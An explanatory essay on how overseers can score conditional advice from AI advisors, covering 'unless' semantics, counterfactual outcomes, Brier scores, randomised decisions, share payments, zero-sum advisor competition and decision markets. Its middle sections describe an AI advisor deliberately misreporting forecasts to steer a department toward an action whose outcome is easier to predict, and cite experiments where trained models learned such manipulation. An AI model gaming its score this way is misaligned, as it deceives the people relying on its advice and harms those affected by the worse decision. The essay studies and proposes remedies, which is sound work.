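# Evaluating Conditional Recommendations from AI Advisors

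## What "do X unless Y" claims, and why outcomes seldom settle it

A conditional recommendation is advice to take an action unless, or only if, a stated event occurs. For example, a doctor might tell a patient to stay on the tablets unless the rash spreads. Military staffs and economists also give such advice, and now AI systems do too. People who rely on an advisor want to know how good the advice has been, but when it contains an "unless", they can learn this from outcomes less often than one might expect.

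In an invented case, an AI system advises a city health department in January to keep its mask rule for eight more weeks unless weekly hospital admissions for respiratory infection fall below 200. Keeping the rule is the action, X, and admissions falling below 200 is the exception, Y. In March, an overseer, the person or body that judges the advisor (here perhaps a committee of the city council), has to decide whether the advice was good. By then the department has kept the rule in clinics but dropped it in schools, weekly admissions have fallen below 200 only once, to 198, and nobody knows how full the hospitals would have been if the rule had ended in January.

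Software already advises people on decisions this serious, though most of the advice researchers have studied is simpler than the mask rule. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) mentions a chest X-ray advisor, used by hundreds of institutions in 13 countries, that offers a diagnosis after the radiologist has formed one. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a formula based mainly on age and criminal history recommends either cash bail or release on a signature, and the judge decides. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judge went against the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where the court had supplied it.

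The phrase "conditional recommendation" has a different meaning in medicine. Under GRADE, a widely used system for rating evidence and advice, guideline panels make a strong recommendation when a treatment's benefits clearly outweigh its harms, and a conditional or weak one when the balance is less clear, as Guyatt explains in *Core GRADE 7* (2025). In the *European society for organ transplantation clinical practice guideline on prevention and treatment*, which deals with failing lung transplants, the label means that most informed patients would choose the treatment but a substantial number would not. The choice there depends on the patient's own values, not on whether a later event occurs.

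### Two readings of "unless"

Textbooks traditionally treat "unless" as "if not". The mask-rule advice then means "if admissions do not fall below 200, keep the rule", which leaves open what the department should do if they do. On the strong reading, the exception is the only circumstance in which the advice lapses, and if it occurs, the department should drop the rule. Von Fintel (1991), in *Exceptive Conditionals*, defends the strong reading, partly by pointing to sentences that sound wrong, such as "Keep the rule unless admissions fall below 200 and unless a vaccine arrives". He explains that each "unless" presents its own exception as the only one, so the two contradict each other.

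Ordinary speakers' judgments fall between the two readings. In *Unless, exceptives, and the pragmatics of conditionals*, Nadathur and Lassiter showed people displays of 20 red and blue marbles and asked whether sentences such as "Every marble has a dot unless it is blue" were true. In the displays for this sentence, every red marble had a dot, so the sentence was always true on the if-not reading, and the experimenters varied only how many blue marbles had dots. When no blue marbles had dots, 97.9% of the answers were "true". The figure fell to 41.3% when a fifth of them had dots and to 14.7% when all of them did. When "if it is not blue" replaced "unless it is blue", the figure for displays where every marble had a dot was 66.7%.

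If "unless" simply meant "if not", the acceptance rate should have stayed high throughout. If the strong reading were part of the literal meaning, the rate should have fallen far below 41.3%, since the same 155 people accepted plainly false sentences only 2.4% of the time. Nadathur and Lassiter conclude that hearers infer the strong reading and that a speaker can cancel it. For example, a speaker can say that the answer is no unless you ask, then add that it may be no even if you do. Hearers reject almost outright an "unless" that makes no difference.

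These percentages come from descriptions of marbles, so how far they apply to instructions about mask rules is a guess. But the practical consequence for an overseer seems clear enough. A department that keeps its rule with admissions at 150 has gone against the advice on the strong reading, but not on the if-not reading. The overseer needs the advisor to say which reading it means before the eight weeks begin, because afterwards each party will prefer the one that suits it.

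### Four outcomes, at most one of them visible

An overseer can check the comparison behind an instruction, though the instruction itself is neither true nor false. The comparison needs a measure of which outcome is better, since a rule that keeps 150 people out of hospital may or may not be worth eight weeks of masks in schools. Suppose the department and the committee have agreed on a total that counts both the admissions and the burden of the rule. Four results then matter.

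| | Admissions stay at 200 or more | Admissions fall below 200 |
|---|---|---|
| The department keeps the rule | A | B |
| The department drops the rule | C | D |

On either reading, the advice implies that A is better than C, and the strong reading adds that D is better than B. But one city in one winter produces at most one of these four outcomes. If the department keeps the rule and admissions stay high, the committee sees only A, which isn't enough to tell whether the advice was good. A may be terrible because the winter was bad, even though C would have been worse. Or A may be good, but C would have been just as good without the masks.

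Statisticians call results like these potential outcomes, and the one that would have followed from the action not taken is the counterfactual outcome. Nobody can observe the results of both receiving and not receiving a treatment on the same unit. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave this difficulty its usual name, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. In one of his examples, a fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme cannot spend the same year on the standard one. Another example is a light switch. Someone who flicks it feels that they have seen both outcomes, but only because they assume that the room would otherwise have stayed dark.

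The mask rule is much more like the arithmetic programme. A department could lift the rule in March and see what happens, but by then the wave of infections would have changed, and the city would no longer be comparable to the city as it was when the rule began.

The Dane County hearings have the same gap. When the judge requires cash bail, nobody learns how the defendant would have behaved if released on a signature bond. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can see.

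Holland describes two ways around the problem. A scientist may assume that conditions hold steady and use an earlier measurement in place of the missing one. A statistician may instead estimate the average effect over many units, some treated and some not, without trying to find the effect on any single unit. Both approaches depend on assumptions that the data cannot test, though good experimental design makes them easier to believe. Averaging is more promising for an overseer because it offers some hope of grading an advisor over many recommendations, though hardly any of grading a single recommendation.

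### What goes wrong before anyone keeps score

So far the example has assumed that the committee knows which of the four cells the city is in. Knowing this requires a resolution, which is a ruling of yes, no or unclear on whether a stated event happened. Resolution can fail in several ways.

- The department ignores the advice, or follows half of it. A city with masks in clinics and none in schools has neither kept the rule nor dropped it.
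- The exception is unclear. Does a patient who comes in with a broken hip and then tests positive count towards the 200? Does a week at 198 count if the hospitals later correct it to 206? Someone has to rule on this, and the ruling may settle the grade.
- The exception comes late. Admissions fall below 200 in week seven, or they fall in week three and the figures arrive in week six, by which time the department has gone against the advice without knowing it.
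- The action changes the exception. Masks lower admissions, which is the reason for having the rule.
- People dispute the outcome. Councillors may accept every number and still disagree about whether it was a good winter. An advisor can make this worse with loose wording, since "unless the situation improves materially" fits almost any set of figures.

The fourth of these is a bigger problem than it first seems, because the table's comparisons no longer apply. Suppose that in week five admissions would be 190 with the rule in force and 230 without it. The exception then occurs only because the department followed the advice. The city is in cell B if it keeps the rule and in cell C if it drops it, but the advice compared A with C and D with B, and neither comparison matches the department's actual choice between B and C. On the strong reading, the department should now drop the rule that brought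 admissions down, and they may well climb back above 200 the following week. An exception that the action cannot affect, such as the delivery of a vaccine by a certain date, avoids this problem. Advisors will still often prefer exceptions that the action can affect, because the quantity an action affects is usually the one people care about.

### Scoring the prediction inside the advice

An overseer who cannot score the recommendation may still be able to score a prediction that comes with it. For example, the AI system might add that if the department keeps the rule and admissions stay at 200 or above, the city's hospitals have a 70% chance of getting through the eight weeks without cancelling planned operations.

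This works like a bet that the bookmaker refunds if its condition fails. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti proposed in the 1930s that "if A, then C" is true if A and C both hold, false if A holds and C does not, and null if A does not hold. Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2020), in *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals*, match these values to a bet that is won, lost or called off. An overseer who follows the same rule leaves the forecast unscored if the department drops the masks or the exception happens.

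Half-met conditions are harder to score. If the condition is indeterminate, as with masks in clinics only, de Finetti's table again gives null. A rival table, from William Cooper and John Cantwell, gives the conditional the value of its second half whenever the first half is not plainly false, so the forecast would be scored. Égré and colleagues remark that the betting idea does not settle the matter. Leaving such forecasts unscored looks like the safer default, because scoring them means grading the advisor on a policy that nobody ran. But a department can then void an embarrassing forecast by following the advice halfway.

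When the condition holds, the overseer needs a formula for scoring the forecast. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score when it reports the probabilities it actually believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 that the hospitals will get through without cancelling scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if they do and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if they do not.

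To see why honesty pays, suppose that the advisor really believes 0.7.

| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.30 |

The advisor gets its best Brier score by forecasting 0.7, and any higher or lower forecast scores worse. The last column uses the distance between forecast and outcome without squaring it. An advisor can improve its score on this measure by claiming certainty it does not have, even though the measure looks just as reasonable as the Brier score.

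Weather forecasters were the first to face this problem. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to game it. In his worked example, ten forecasts of rain or no rain score 0.19. A forecaster with no skill who gave the true frequency of rain, 30%, every day would have scored 0.42. Brier added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both rain and no rain, so his scale runs from 0 to 2. On the 0-to-1 scale above, his figures become 0.095 and 0.21.

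A good score here shows that the advisor knew roughly what to expect with the rule in place, but it doesn't show that the rule was worth keeping. If the hospitals would also have had a 70% chance of getting through without masks, the forecast was excellent, but the recommendation inconvenienced the city for eight weeks without improving the hospitals' chances.

### Seeing the rule kept and keeping it

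Asking the advisor for two forecasts, one for each action, and comparing them does not fully solve this problem. The advisor has reason to be honest in both, because the overseer scores only the forecast for the action taken, and the advisor doesn't know in advance which that will be. But an honest forecast of what will happen if an action is taken can reflect the circumstances in which people would take it, as well as the effects of the action itself.

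In another invented example, half of 100 cities face a severe wave and the other half a mild one. Health departments that see a severe wave coming tend to keep their mask rules. In every city, keeping the rule cuts the chance that hospitals cancel operations by ten percentage points, from 60% to 50% in a severe wave and from 20% to 10% in a mild one.

| | Cities that keep the rule | Of these, hospitals cancel | Cities that drop the rule | Of these, hospitals cancel |
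|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe wave | 40 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Mild wave | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| All | 50 | 21 (42%) | 50 | 14 (28%) |

An advisor that does not know which wave a city faces gets its best expected Brier score by forecasting 42% for a city that keeps the rule and 28% for a city that drops it. Both are correct probabilities of the outcome given X, based on the association observed between what departments do and what follows. But a department that reads them as the results of its own choice will mistakenly drop the rule. Hospitals would cancel operations in 30 of the 100 cities if all of them kept the rule, and in 40 if all of them dropped it. These are the probabilities of the outcome if we do X, often written P(outcome | do X), and they favor keeping the rule.

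The forecast for cities that keep the rule is worse because keeping it is evidence of a severe wave. The two kinds of probability differ whenever decision-makers act on something that affects the outcome but is missing from the forecast. They agree within a single row of the table, so an advisor given the size of the wave could report 50% versus 60% and the department would choose correctly. An overseer can seldom verify whether a real advisor has all the relevant information that influenced the decision. Conditional markets, which refund every trade unless a stated event or decision occurs, have the same problem.

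### A hundred recommendations

To see how many recommendations can still be scored after these problems are accounted for, suppose an AI advisor makes 100 recommendations like the mask rule to various cities, and an overseer uses the if-not reading. The numbers below are invented for illustration, except for the share of departments doing something else (16 out of 65), which is taken from the rate at which the Dane County judge went against the formula.

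| Why the recommendation drops out | Lost | Left |
|---|---|---|
| The exception clearly happened, so the advice lapsed | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody can say whether, or when, the exception happened | 15 | 65 |
| The department did something else | 16 | 49 |
| The department followed half of the advice | 10 | 39 |
| The action itself may have decided whether the exception happened | 9 | 30 |
| People dispute the outcome, or nobody recorded it | 10 | 20 |
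| The advisor gave no probability | 12 | 8 |

Eight recommendations receive a Brier score. On the strong reading, the 20 recommendations at the top of the table count again as advice to drop the rule, and they would add two or three more scores if they were lost at the same rate. The bottom row shows the largest avoidable loss, because an overseer can require a probability with every recommendation. Most of the other losses depend on events and on what other people do. Nobody knows what the other action would have led to for any of the eight scored recommendations.

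Eight cases is also a very small sample. Suppose the true chance of a good outcome in each case was 70%, and an honest advisor said 70% while an overconfident one said 90%. If the outcomes are independent, the overconfident advisor scores better whenever at most one of the eight is bad, which happens about one time in four.

The eight are also not a fair sample of the hundred, because they come from departments that followed the advice. Wolczynski and colleagues point out that people's acceptance of AI advice varies with their own confidence and the confidence the system reports, and that people reject some good advice and accept some bad. So an advisor that reports more confidence may have a different set of forecasts scored. A second advisor will be scored on its own eight, from other cities and winters. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they refer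 to exactly the same set of situations, because some situations are easier to predict than others. An advisor with a run of easy winters can therefore score higher than one with better judgement.

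## What a score can make an advisor reveal

An advisor has less reason to be honest about every action once it can tell which forecast the overseer will score. If a department always takes the action with the better forecast, the advisor can choose the action by adjusting its forecasts, and a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees honesty.

Suppose the AI system in the mask-rule example believes the city's hospitals have a 60% chance of getting through the eight weeks without cancelling operations if the department keeps the rule, and a 10% chance if the department drops it. If the system reports 60% and 10%, the department keeps the rule, and the system expects a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. If it reports 5% and 10%, the department drops the rule, and the system expects 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Lower scores are better, so the system improves its expected score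 by persuading the department to drop the rule, even though it believes the hospitals will then probably have to cancel operations. Its record will still look excellent, because the 10% forecast was honest and nobody can test the 5% forecast once the department has dropped the rule.

The lie improves the advisor's expected score because an outcome with a 10% chance is easier to forecast than one with a 60% chance. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that replacing the Brier score with a similar formula does not help. Hudson (2024) explains in *Joint Scoring Rules* that their result covers every symmetric score, meaning one that treats good and bad outcomes alike. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no symmetric score can guarantee that a lone expert will lead the decision maker to the best action and forecast that action honestly.

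Some natural corrections fail too. An overseer might reward the advisor only for improving on an earlier forecast. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B 80%, while an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. The expert can't improve the forecast for B, so it earns nothing if the manager hires B. By reporting a chance below 70% for B, it gets A hired and is rewarded for its better forecast of A. (Conditional markets pay traders in much the same way, and their prices have their own biases.) Or the overseer might adjust for the difficulty of the question by subtracting p(1 − p), the expected Brier score of an honest forecast of p, from the advisor's Brier score. But the result is no longer a proper score, and an advisor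 that believes the probability is 10% would do best by reporting 30%.

This can matter even if an AI system has no wish to deceive anyone. Hudson points out that the behavior can arise if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers or customers keep only the systems that score well.

### Leaving a few decisions to chance

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, describe a way to make the advisor honest about every action. The decision maker chooses an action at random, giving each one a nonzero chance, and then divides the advisor's score by the chance that the chosen action had. If that chance was 5%, the score is multiplied by 20.

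Suppose the department takes the better-looking action 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. The forecast for the less likely action has a small chance of being scored, but its large multiplier cancels this out, so each forecast adds its full expected Brier score to the total.

| Forecasts for keeping and dropping | Expected score from keeping | Expected score from dropping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
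| 60% and 10% (honest) | 0.95 × 0.24 / 0.95 = 0.24 | 0.05 × 0.09 / 0.05 = 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 5% and 10% | 0.05 × 0.54 / 0.05 = 0.54 | 0.95 × 0.09 / 0.95 = 0.09 | 0.63 |

The lie still changes what the department usually does, but the advisor no longer gains from the change and is penalized in full for the false 5%. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will study everything equally only if any question might be marked and the questions less likely to be marked carry more weight. Analysts use the same division when they reweight records of past decisions.

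The method needs both the lottery and the division. With the lottery alone, the advisor in the example would expect 0.23 if it were honest and 0.11 if it lied. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a similar case, in which the decision maker picks at random a third of the time and the forecaster still gains by misreporting.

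Chen and colleagues also prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen, a condition they call full support. If two experts agree about everything except an action that the decision maker will never take, any report earns both the same expected score. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

But the lottery sometimes requires the department to do what it believes is wrong. In a hundred recommendations like this one, about five cities would drop their mask rules because of the lottery, and hospitals in two or three of those cities would cancel operations they could otherwise have carried out. Chen and colleagues admit that it is "not credible behavior" for a manager to risk hiring the slower developer just to keep the forecasts honest. An advisor that doubts the lottery will take place has no reason to be honest about the unlikely action.

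Making the lottery rarer helps the cities but makes the scores vary more. The smallest chance a decision maker can give any action is the largest payment it might owe before the division, divided by its budget. If a forecast can gain or lose at most 1 point and the budget is 20 points, every action needs at least a 5% chance, and a 1% chance would require a budget of 100. In the mask example, an honest advisor averages 0.33, but about one recommendation in 200 scores 16.2, when the department drops the rule by lottery and the hospitals cope anyway. The overseer would need about 130 times as many recommendations to measure that average as precisely as it could measure an honest advisor's plain Brier score with the rule always in place. If only eight recommendations in a hundred are scored, as in the earlier tally, there is a two-in-three chance that the lottery picks the less promising action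 in none of those eight.

*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) presents a test of whether a decision maker knows more than its advisor, and the test has a similar drawback. The decision maker chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one. It scores zero if it takes the safe action, and it can expect a positive score from the risky action only if the advisor recommended the worse option. So a well-informed decision maker can prove that it knows better, but if the bad advice was to take the risky action, it has to follow that advice to prove it.

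The overseer can randomize the action but not whether the exception occurs. Suppose the advice is to keep the rule unless a vaccine arrives by the end of January. The chance that it arrives by then is 20%, and the department will know whether it has before acting. The advisor can give four forecasts, one for each action with and without the vaccine. If the department chooses its action by lottery in both cases, the advisor has reason to be honest in all four forecasts.

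The forecasts for a winter with a vaccine carry only a fifth of the weight, and the overseer will see the less promising action tried in such a winter about once in a hundred recommendations. The overseer can raise the stakes for these forecasts by multiplying their scores by ten, for example, which keeps the scoring proper but makes the scores vary even more. If no vaccine arrives, the overseer has reason to think the two forecasts for a vaccine winter are honest, but no outcome to check them against.

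### Paying the advisor in shares

The department could avoid the lottery by asking an expert to recommend one action and forecast only the result of that action. Oesterheld and Conitzer study this arrangement in *Decision Scoring Rules*, assuming that the principal (the person who decides) always follows the recommendation. They ask which scores make the expert both recommend the best action and forecast its result honestly.

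1. Any reward for accuracy as such spoils the recommendation. Suppose the best action could lead to any of four outcomes with equal probability, and a bad action leads to one bad outcome for certain. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.25 on average for the best action and 1 for the bad one.
2. The expected score of an honest forecast can therefore depend only on the expected utility of the recommended action, which is the average value of its outcomes to the principal. If two actions were equally good but the forecast for one of them earned more, the expert would go on recommending that one even if it became slightly worse.
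3. The score must rise in a straight line with the value that the principal actually obtains. Otherwise the expert would like or dislike risk in places where the principal does not. A score of this shape is the same as a share in the principal's project.
4. The size of the share can depend on the report. The principal offers shares at a rising price, and the price list is the same whatever the expert recommends. The expert buys until the next share would cost more than it expects the share to pay, and the point where it stops reveals the expected utility.

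In the mask example, suppose a winter without cancelled operations is worth 1 and any other winter 0, and the price rises evenly from 0 to 1, so that a quantity q costs q²/2. If the advisor recommends keeping the rule, it expects a full share to pay 0.6. It buys 0.6 of a share for 0.18 and expects 0.36 back, an expected profit of 0.18. If it recommends dropping the rule, it buys 0.1 of a share and expects a profit of 0.005. It therefore recommends keeping the rule, and the overseer can infer from its purchase that it sees a 60% chance of a winter without cancelled operations if the rule is kept.

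With a yes-or-no outcome, the advisor's profit is (outcome − Brier score)/2, where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The overseer can therefore repair the Brier score by adding a bonus for success. The repaired score depends on which outcome is the good one, so it is not symmetric, and the 2010 impossibility result does not apply to it.

The overseer gives up a lot of information in return. It learns that keeping the rule is the better choice and that doing so has a 60% chance of success, but it gets no reliable forecast for dropping the rule. So it can't tell whether the rule makes a large difference or almost none. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it also can't reliably learn the chance of any particular one. An advisor that is certain of a fairly good winter buys the same shares as one that expects either the best winter or the worst, if the average value of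 the outcomes is the same. A committee that worries about disasters has to account for that in the values it sets at the start.

The main practical objection is that those values are hard to set. Hudson notes that people struggle to put what they want into numbers. A firm's share price may serve well enough, but a city has no equivalent. Hudson adds that the approach can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or its ability to report honestly.

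Shares also constrain how a principal can pay several experts. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, in general, no expert may profit from the project's failure, which rules out the short-selling that helps ordinary markets correct prices that are too high. The principal cannot pay experts according to how much they changed its mind, either. If two experts expect the same results, they must expect the same payment, even if one's evidence overturns the plan and the other's changes nothing. As a remedy, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each expert according to what its information seemed worth before anyone heard it.

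Their model suits exceptions best because it lets the principal observe a piece of evidence before acting. The expert names an action for each possible observation, and the principal sells a separate kind of share for each one. For example, one kind might pay only if a vaccine arrives, and another only if none does. An advisor that holds some of both kinds has an incentive to name the best action for both cases.

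Suppose again that the vaccine has a 20% chance of arriving. If it arrives, dropping the rule is the better choice and has a 90% chance of success. If it doesn't, the better choice has a 60% chance. A share for the first case is then worth 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 to the advisor, and a share for the second is worth 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The overseer sees where the advisor stops buying each share and divides by the chance of that case to recover the 90% and the 60%. The overseer can also get the vaccine's chance of arriving from the advisor with an ordinary Brier score, because the department's choice comes after the vaccine's arrival and can't affect it.

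This contract also shows which reading of "unless" the advisor intends, because the advisor has to say what the department should do if the exception happens. It does not work if the mask rule itself affects the exception, as it would if the exception were admissions falling below 200. If no vaccine arrives, the shares for the vaccine case pay nothing, so the overseer knows what the advisor believed about that case but not whether the advisor was right.

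### An advisor with its own interest in the decision

So far the advisor has cared only about its score, but a system built by a company that sells masks may also favor one of the actions. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, studies an expert who has preferences about the decision and forecasts something the decision does not affect, such as whether the vaccine will arrive. He proposes compensating the expert for any loss the decision causes it, so that it has no reason to misreport its forecast. This requires the decision maker to know how much the expert stands to lose, which a company may not disclose.

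AI agents can have a stake of this kind even without a company behind them. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) considers agents that report their confidence and are approved to act alone only if it is high enough. The overseer scores every report against the result, but the agent earns the task reward only if it is approved, and this second incentive distorts its report.

Another remedy is to raise the stakes of the score. Under the lottery scheme, the lie with the smallest expected penalty that still changes the department's decision moves both forecasts to about 35% and adds 0.125 to the expected Brier score. If the mask seller loses $1,000 when the rule ends, or a rival company gains as much, making each Brier point worth $8,000 is enough to keep either one honest. But the unlucky score of 16.2 would then cost an honest advisor almost $130,000. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della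 Penna, 2026) proves more generally that larger stakes can outweigh any limited interest in the decision, but not an advisor's influence over its own grading. That problem arises when someone has to rule on whether an exception happened.

### Two advisors scored against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric score and lets the department always take the best-looking action, but adds a second advisor. Each advisor's result is its own score minus the other's, or minus the average of the others' scores if there are more than two, so the competition is zero-sum. The decision maker is optimistic, meaning it believes the most favorable forecast it receives for each action and then takes the action with the best one.

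Choosing an action whose outcome is easy to forecast no longer helps, because it's easier for both advisors and the difference between their scores stays the same. The table shows the first advisor's expected lead in Brier points if the true chances are again 60% for keeping the rule and 10% for dropping it.

| First advisor (keep, drop) | Second advisor (keep, drop) | The department | First advisor's expected lead |
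|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 10% | 60%, 10% | keeps the rule | 0 |
| 5%, 10% | 60%, 10% | keeps the rule | −0.30 |
| 60%, 90% | 60%, 10% | drops the rule | −0.64 |
| 5%, 10% | 5%, 10% | drops the rule | 0 |
| 60%, 10% | 5%, 10% | keeps the rule | +0.30 |

An advisor that understates the better action's prospects or overstates the worse one's loses to an honest rival. If both advisors tell the same lie (fourth row), either can gain 0.30 by switching to the truth (last row). Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, a state in which no advisor can do better by changing its own report, the department takes the best action and gets honest forecasts for it. Among symmetric scores, Hudson shows, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. An overseer that wants honest conditional forecasts therefore has to build the competition deliberately, because other training setups are unlikely to produce the same incentive.

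The proof assumes that all the advisors know the true probabilities, which Hudson names as the main assumption for future theory to relax. Two real systems with different hospital data would disagree even when both were honest, and an optimistic department would tend to follow whichever one had erred toward optimism. Two copies of one model share the same information, but also the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that masks do nothing, they tie at zero every time. The scores show only which advisor is better, so an overseer also needs an ordinary Brier score to tell whether either is any good.

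Forecasts for actions that the department doesn't take are also less reliable. They don't affect the score, so an advisor has no reason to lie about them but little reason to take care. A very bad forecast is still risky for the advisor, because the rival can exploit it by steering the department towards that action. A department that wants careful forecasts for other actions can choose at random among the actions it finds acceptable. Chen and colleagues would require it to give even disastrous actions a chance, but under some conditions on how it randomises, it can exclude them.

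Hudson tested the idea on small models in an artificial setting with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could raise a model's score through its forecasts' influence on the decision. Models trained in the ordinary way became more accurate about the actions the decision maker took, but their accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy increased and the decision maker's results kept improving. Zero-sum training also removed the manipulation from models that had already learned it. This is decent evidence that the incentive works as the theory predicts when the conditions are right, though the experimenter knew the true probability of every outcome, which no overseer of real advice does.

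When advice has an exception, and the department will know whether it applies before acting, the overseer can hold a separate competition for each case. Both advisors forecast the results of keeping and dropping the rule, with and without a vaccine. As long as a vaccine might arrive, each advisor has a reason to be honest about the best action if it does. If it arrives, the overseer also learns which advisor forecast that case better. If it doesn't, the overseer can see whether they disagreed about that case but can't tell whose forecast was better.

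### Which outcomes to ask about

All of these scores start from a list of outcomes that the overseer has written. In the mask example, the list covered only whether hospitals would cancel operations and left out staff sickness and missed schooling. A longer list might include the outcomes that matter, but it might also give the committee more forecasts than it can use. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) looks for a way to make the advisors supply the list.

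In their example, a firm can keep its old software or install a new version. It values the four outcomes at 10 for exceeding the target, 9 for meeting it, 5 for a minor failure and 0 for a major one. The chances of these outcomes, in that order, are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5% with the old software and 45%, 30%, 5% and 20% with the new. When the advisor groups outcomes, the firm assumes that each outcome in the group is equally likely.

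| Outcomes the advisor distinguishes | Expected value, old | Expected value, new | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 7.60 | 7.45 | Old |
| Success, minor failure, major failure | 7.90 | 7.38 | Old |
| Success, failure | 7.40 | 7.75 | New |

Merging the two kinds of success does no harm, but also merging the two kinds of failure hides the new version's higher risk of a major failure and leads the firm to make the wrong choice.

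Hudson and colleagues prove that no score can make a single advisor reliably give the shortest adequate list. Sometimes the firm needs no distinctions, so under any score that works, an advisor that offers none must be able to earn the top score. The advisor can then offer none every time, and the firm won't notice what it has missed.

A second advisor solves this too. In what Hudson and colleagues call the second opinion mechanism, the first advisor proposes a list, and the second either repeats it or splits some of its outcomes further. Each list is rated for simplicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The first advisor gets twice the simplicity of its own list minus the simplicity of the second advisor's list, and the second advisor loses the same number of points. If the first list has a simplicity of 0.8 and the second advisor repeats it, the first gets 0.8 points and the second loses 0.8. If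 the second advisor adds detail that lowers the simplicity to 0.5 without changing the decision, it loses 1.1 points, which is worse than if it had repeated the list. But if the added detail changes the decision, 4 points also move from the first advisor to the second, which leaves them at −2.9 and +2.9. The first advisor therefore does best by proposing the simplest list to which nobody can add a detail that would change the decision.

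This list can be longer than necessary, because one detail may change the decision and a further detail may change it back. If the overseer wants only the shortest list that leads to the right decision, Hudson and colleagues let the first advisor reply with a further split and reward it if the reply restores the original choice. Both versions assume that the advisors share the same beliefs, know how the overseer decides, and care only about their points.

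In one experiment, the language model Claude Opus 5 wrote tests to help a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, decide which of two programs was better without seeing the code. Opus wrote nearly 14 tests on average when given a simple request. Strong demands for brevity cut this to just under two, but Sonnet then judged less accurately. When the prompt described the second opinion or rebuttal game and told Opus to maximise its score, Opus wrote fewer tests than with the ordinary prompts and Sonnet judged more accurately. Only the first move of the game took place, so the result shows that the rules describe a good list clearly, but it is weaker evidence about whether real competition would force an advisor to write one.

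Hudson and colleagues also trained eight open models on the rewards themselves. Six of them came to use fewer tests, while the smallest model came to use many more. Accuracy fell significantly in only one of the eight.

An exception is a distinction of the same sort. An advisor that says "unless a vaccine arrives" is telling the department that the right action differs between winters with and without a vaccine. An overseer could adapt the second opinion mechanism to reward a second advisor for naming an exception that the first left out, such as a new variant that the masks don't stop. The first advisor would then have reason to include every exception that changes the decision and leave out those that only protect it from blame. This would work only for exceptions that at least one advisor can foresee. If neither foresees the new variant, both will omit it, and the department will have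 no warning that the list is incomplete.

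## Bets that are cancelled when the condition fails

Instead of paying one or two advisors, an overseer can open the question to anyone willing to bet on it. In the mask-rule example, the city council could set up two conditional markets. One would sell shares that pay $1 if the city's hospitals get through the eight weeks without cancelling operations, and would refund everyone if the department dropped the rule. The other would sell the same shares but refund everyone if the department kept the rule. A set of conditional markets with one for each option is called a decision market. The committee could compare its prices with the AI system's forecasts for both actions.

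A trader in the first market only needs to consider winters in which the department keeps the rule, because the trader gets the money back in any other winter. Suppose a share costs 50 cents, the trader thinks hospitals would cope in 58% of those winters, and the department is as likely to keep the rule as to drop it. The expected profit is 0.5 × (58 − 50) = 4 cents. At a price of 58 cents, it would be zero however likely the department is to keep the rule. Trading should therefore push the price towards the probability of the outcome given that the condition holds.

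An exchange can get the same number without refunds. In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson splits a dollar into shares that pay out in different circumstances. The mask rule would have four such shares, and exactly one would pay $1.

| Price of a share that pays if | Hospitals cope | Hospitals cancel | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| the department keeps the rule | 29 cents | 21 cents | 50 cents |
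| the department drops the rule | 36 cents | 14 cents | 50 cents |

Dividing the first column by the last gives a 58% chance that hospitals cope if the department keeps the rule and a 72% chance if it drops the rule.

Hanson wants governments to act on such numbers. He described decision markets in 1999 and soon called government by these markets "futarchy", as he recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Voters and their representatives would choose a measure of national welfare, traders would bet on how each policy would affect it, and the government would adopt a policy if its price was clearly better. If the prices go against a policy, its market shuts down because the outcome that traders were betting on can no longer occur, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) explains.

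The prices in the table come from the hundred invented cities described earlier, where the mask rule helped everywhere but departments tended to keep it in severe waves. Traders who know this and bet sensibly will produce these prices. Under futarchy, the city would then make the wrong choice and drop the rule, because 72% is better than 58%.

### Prices that reflect what a decision reveals

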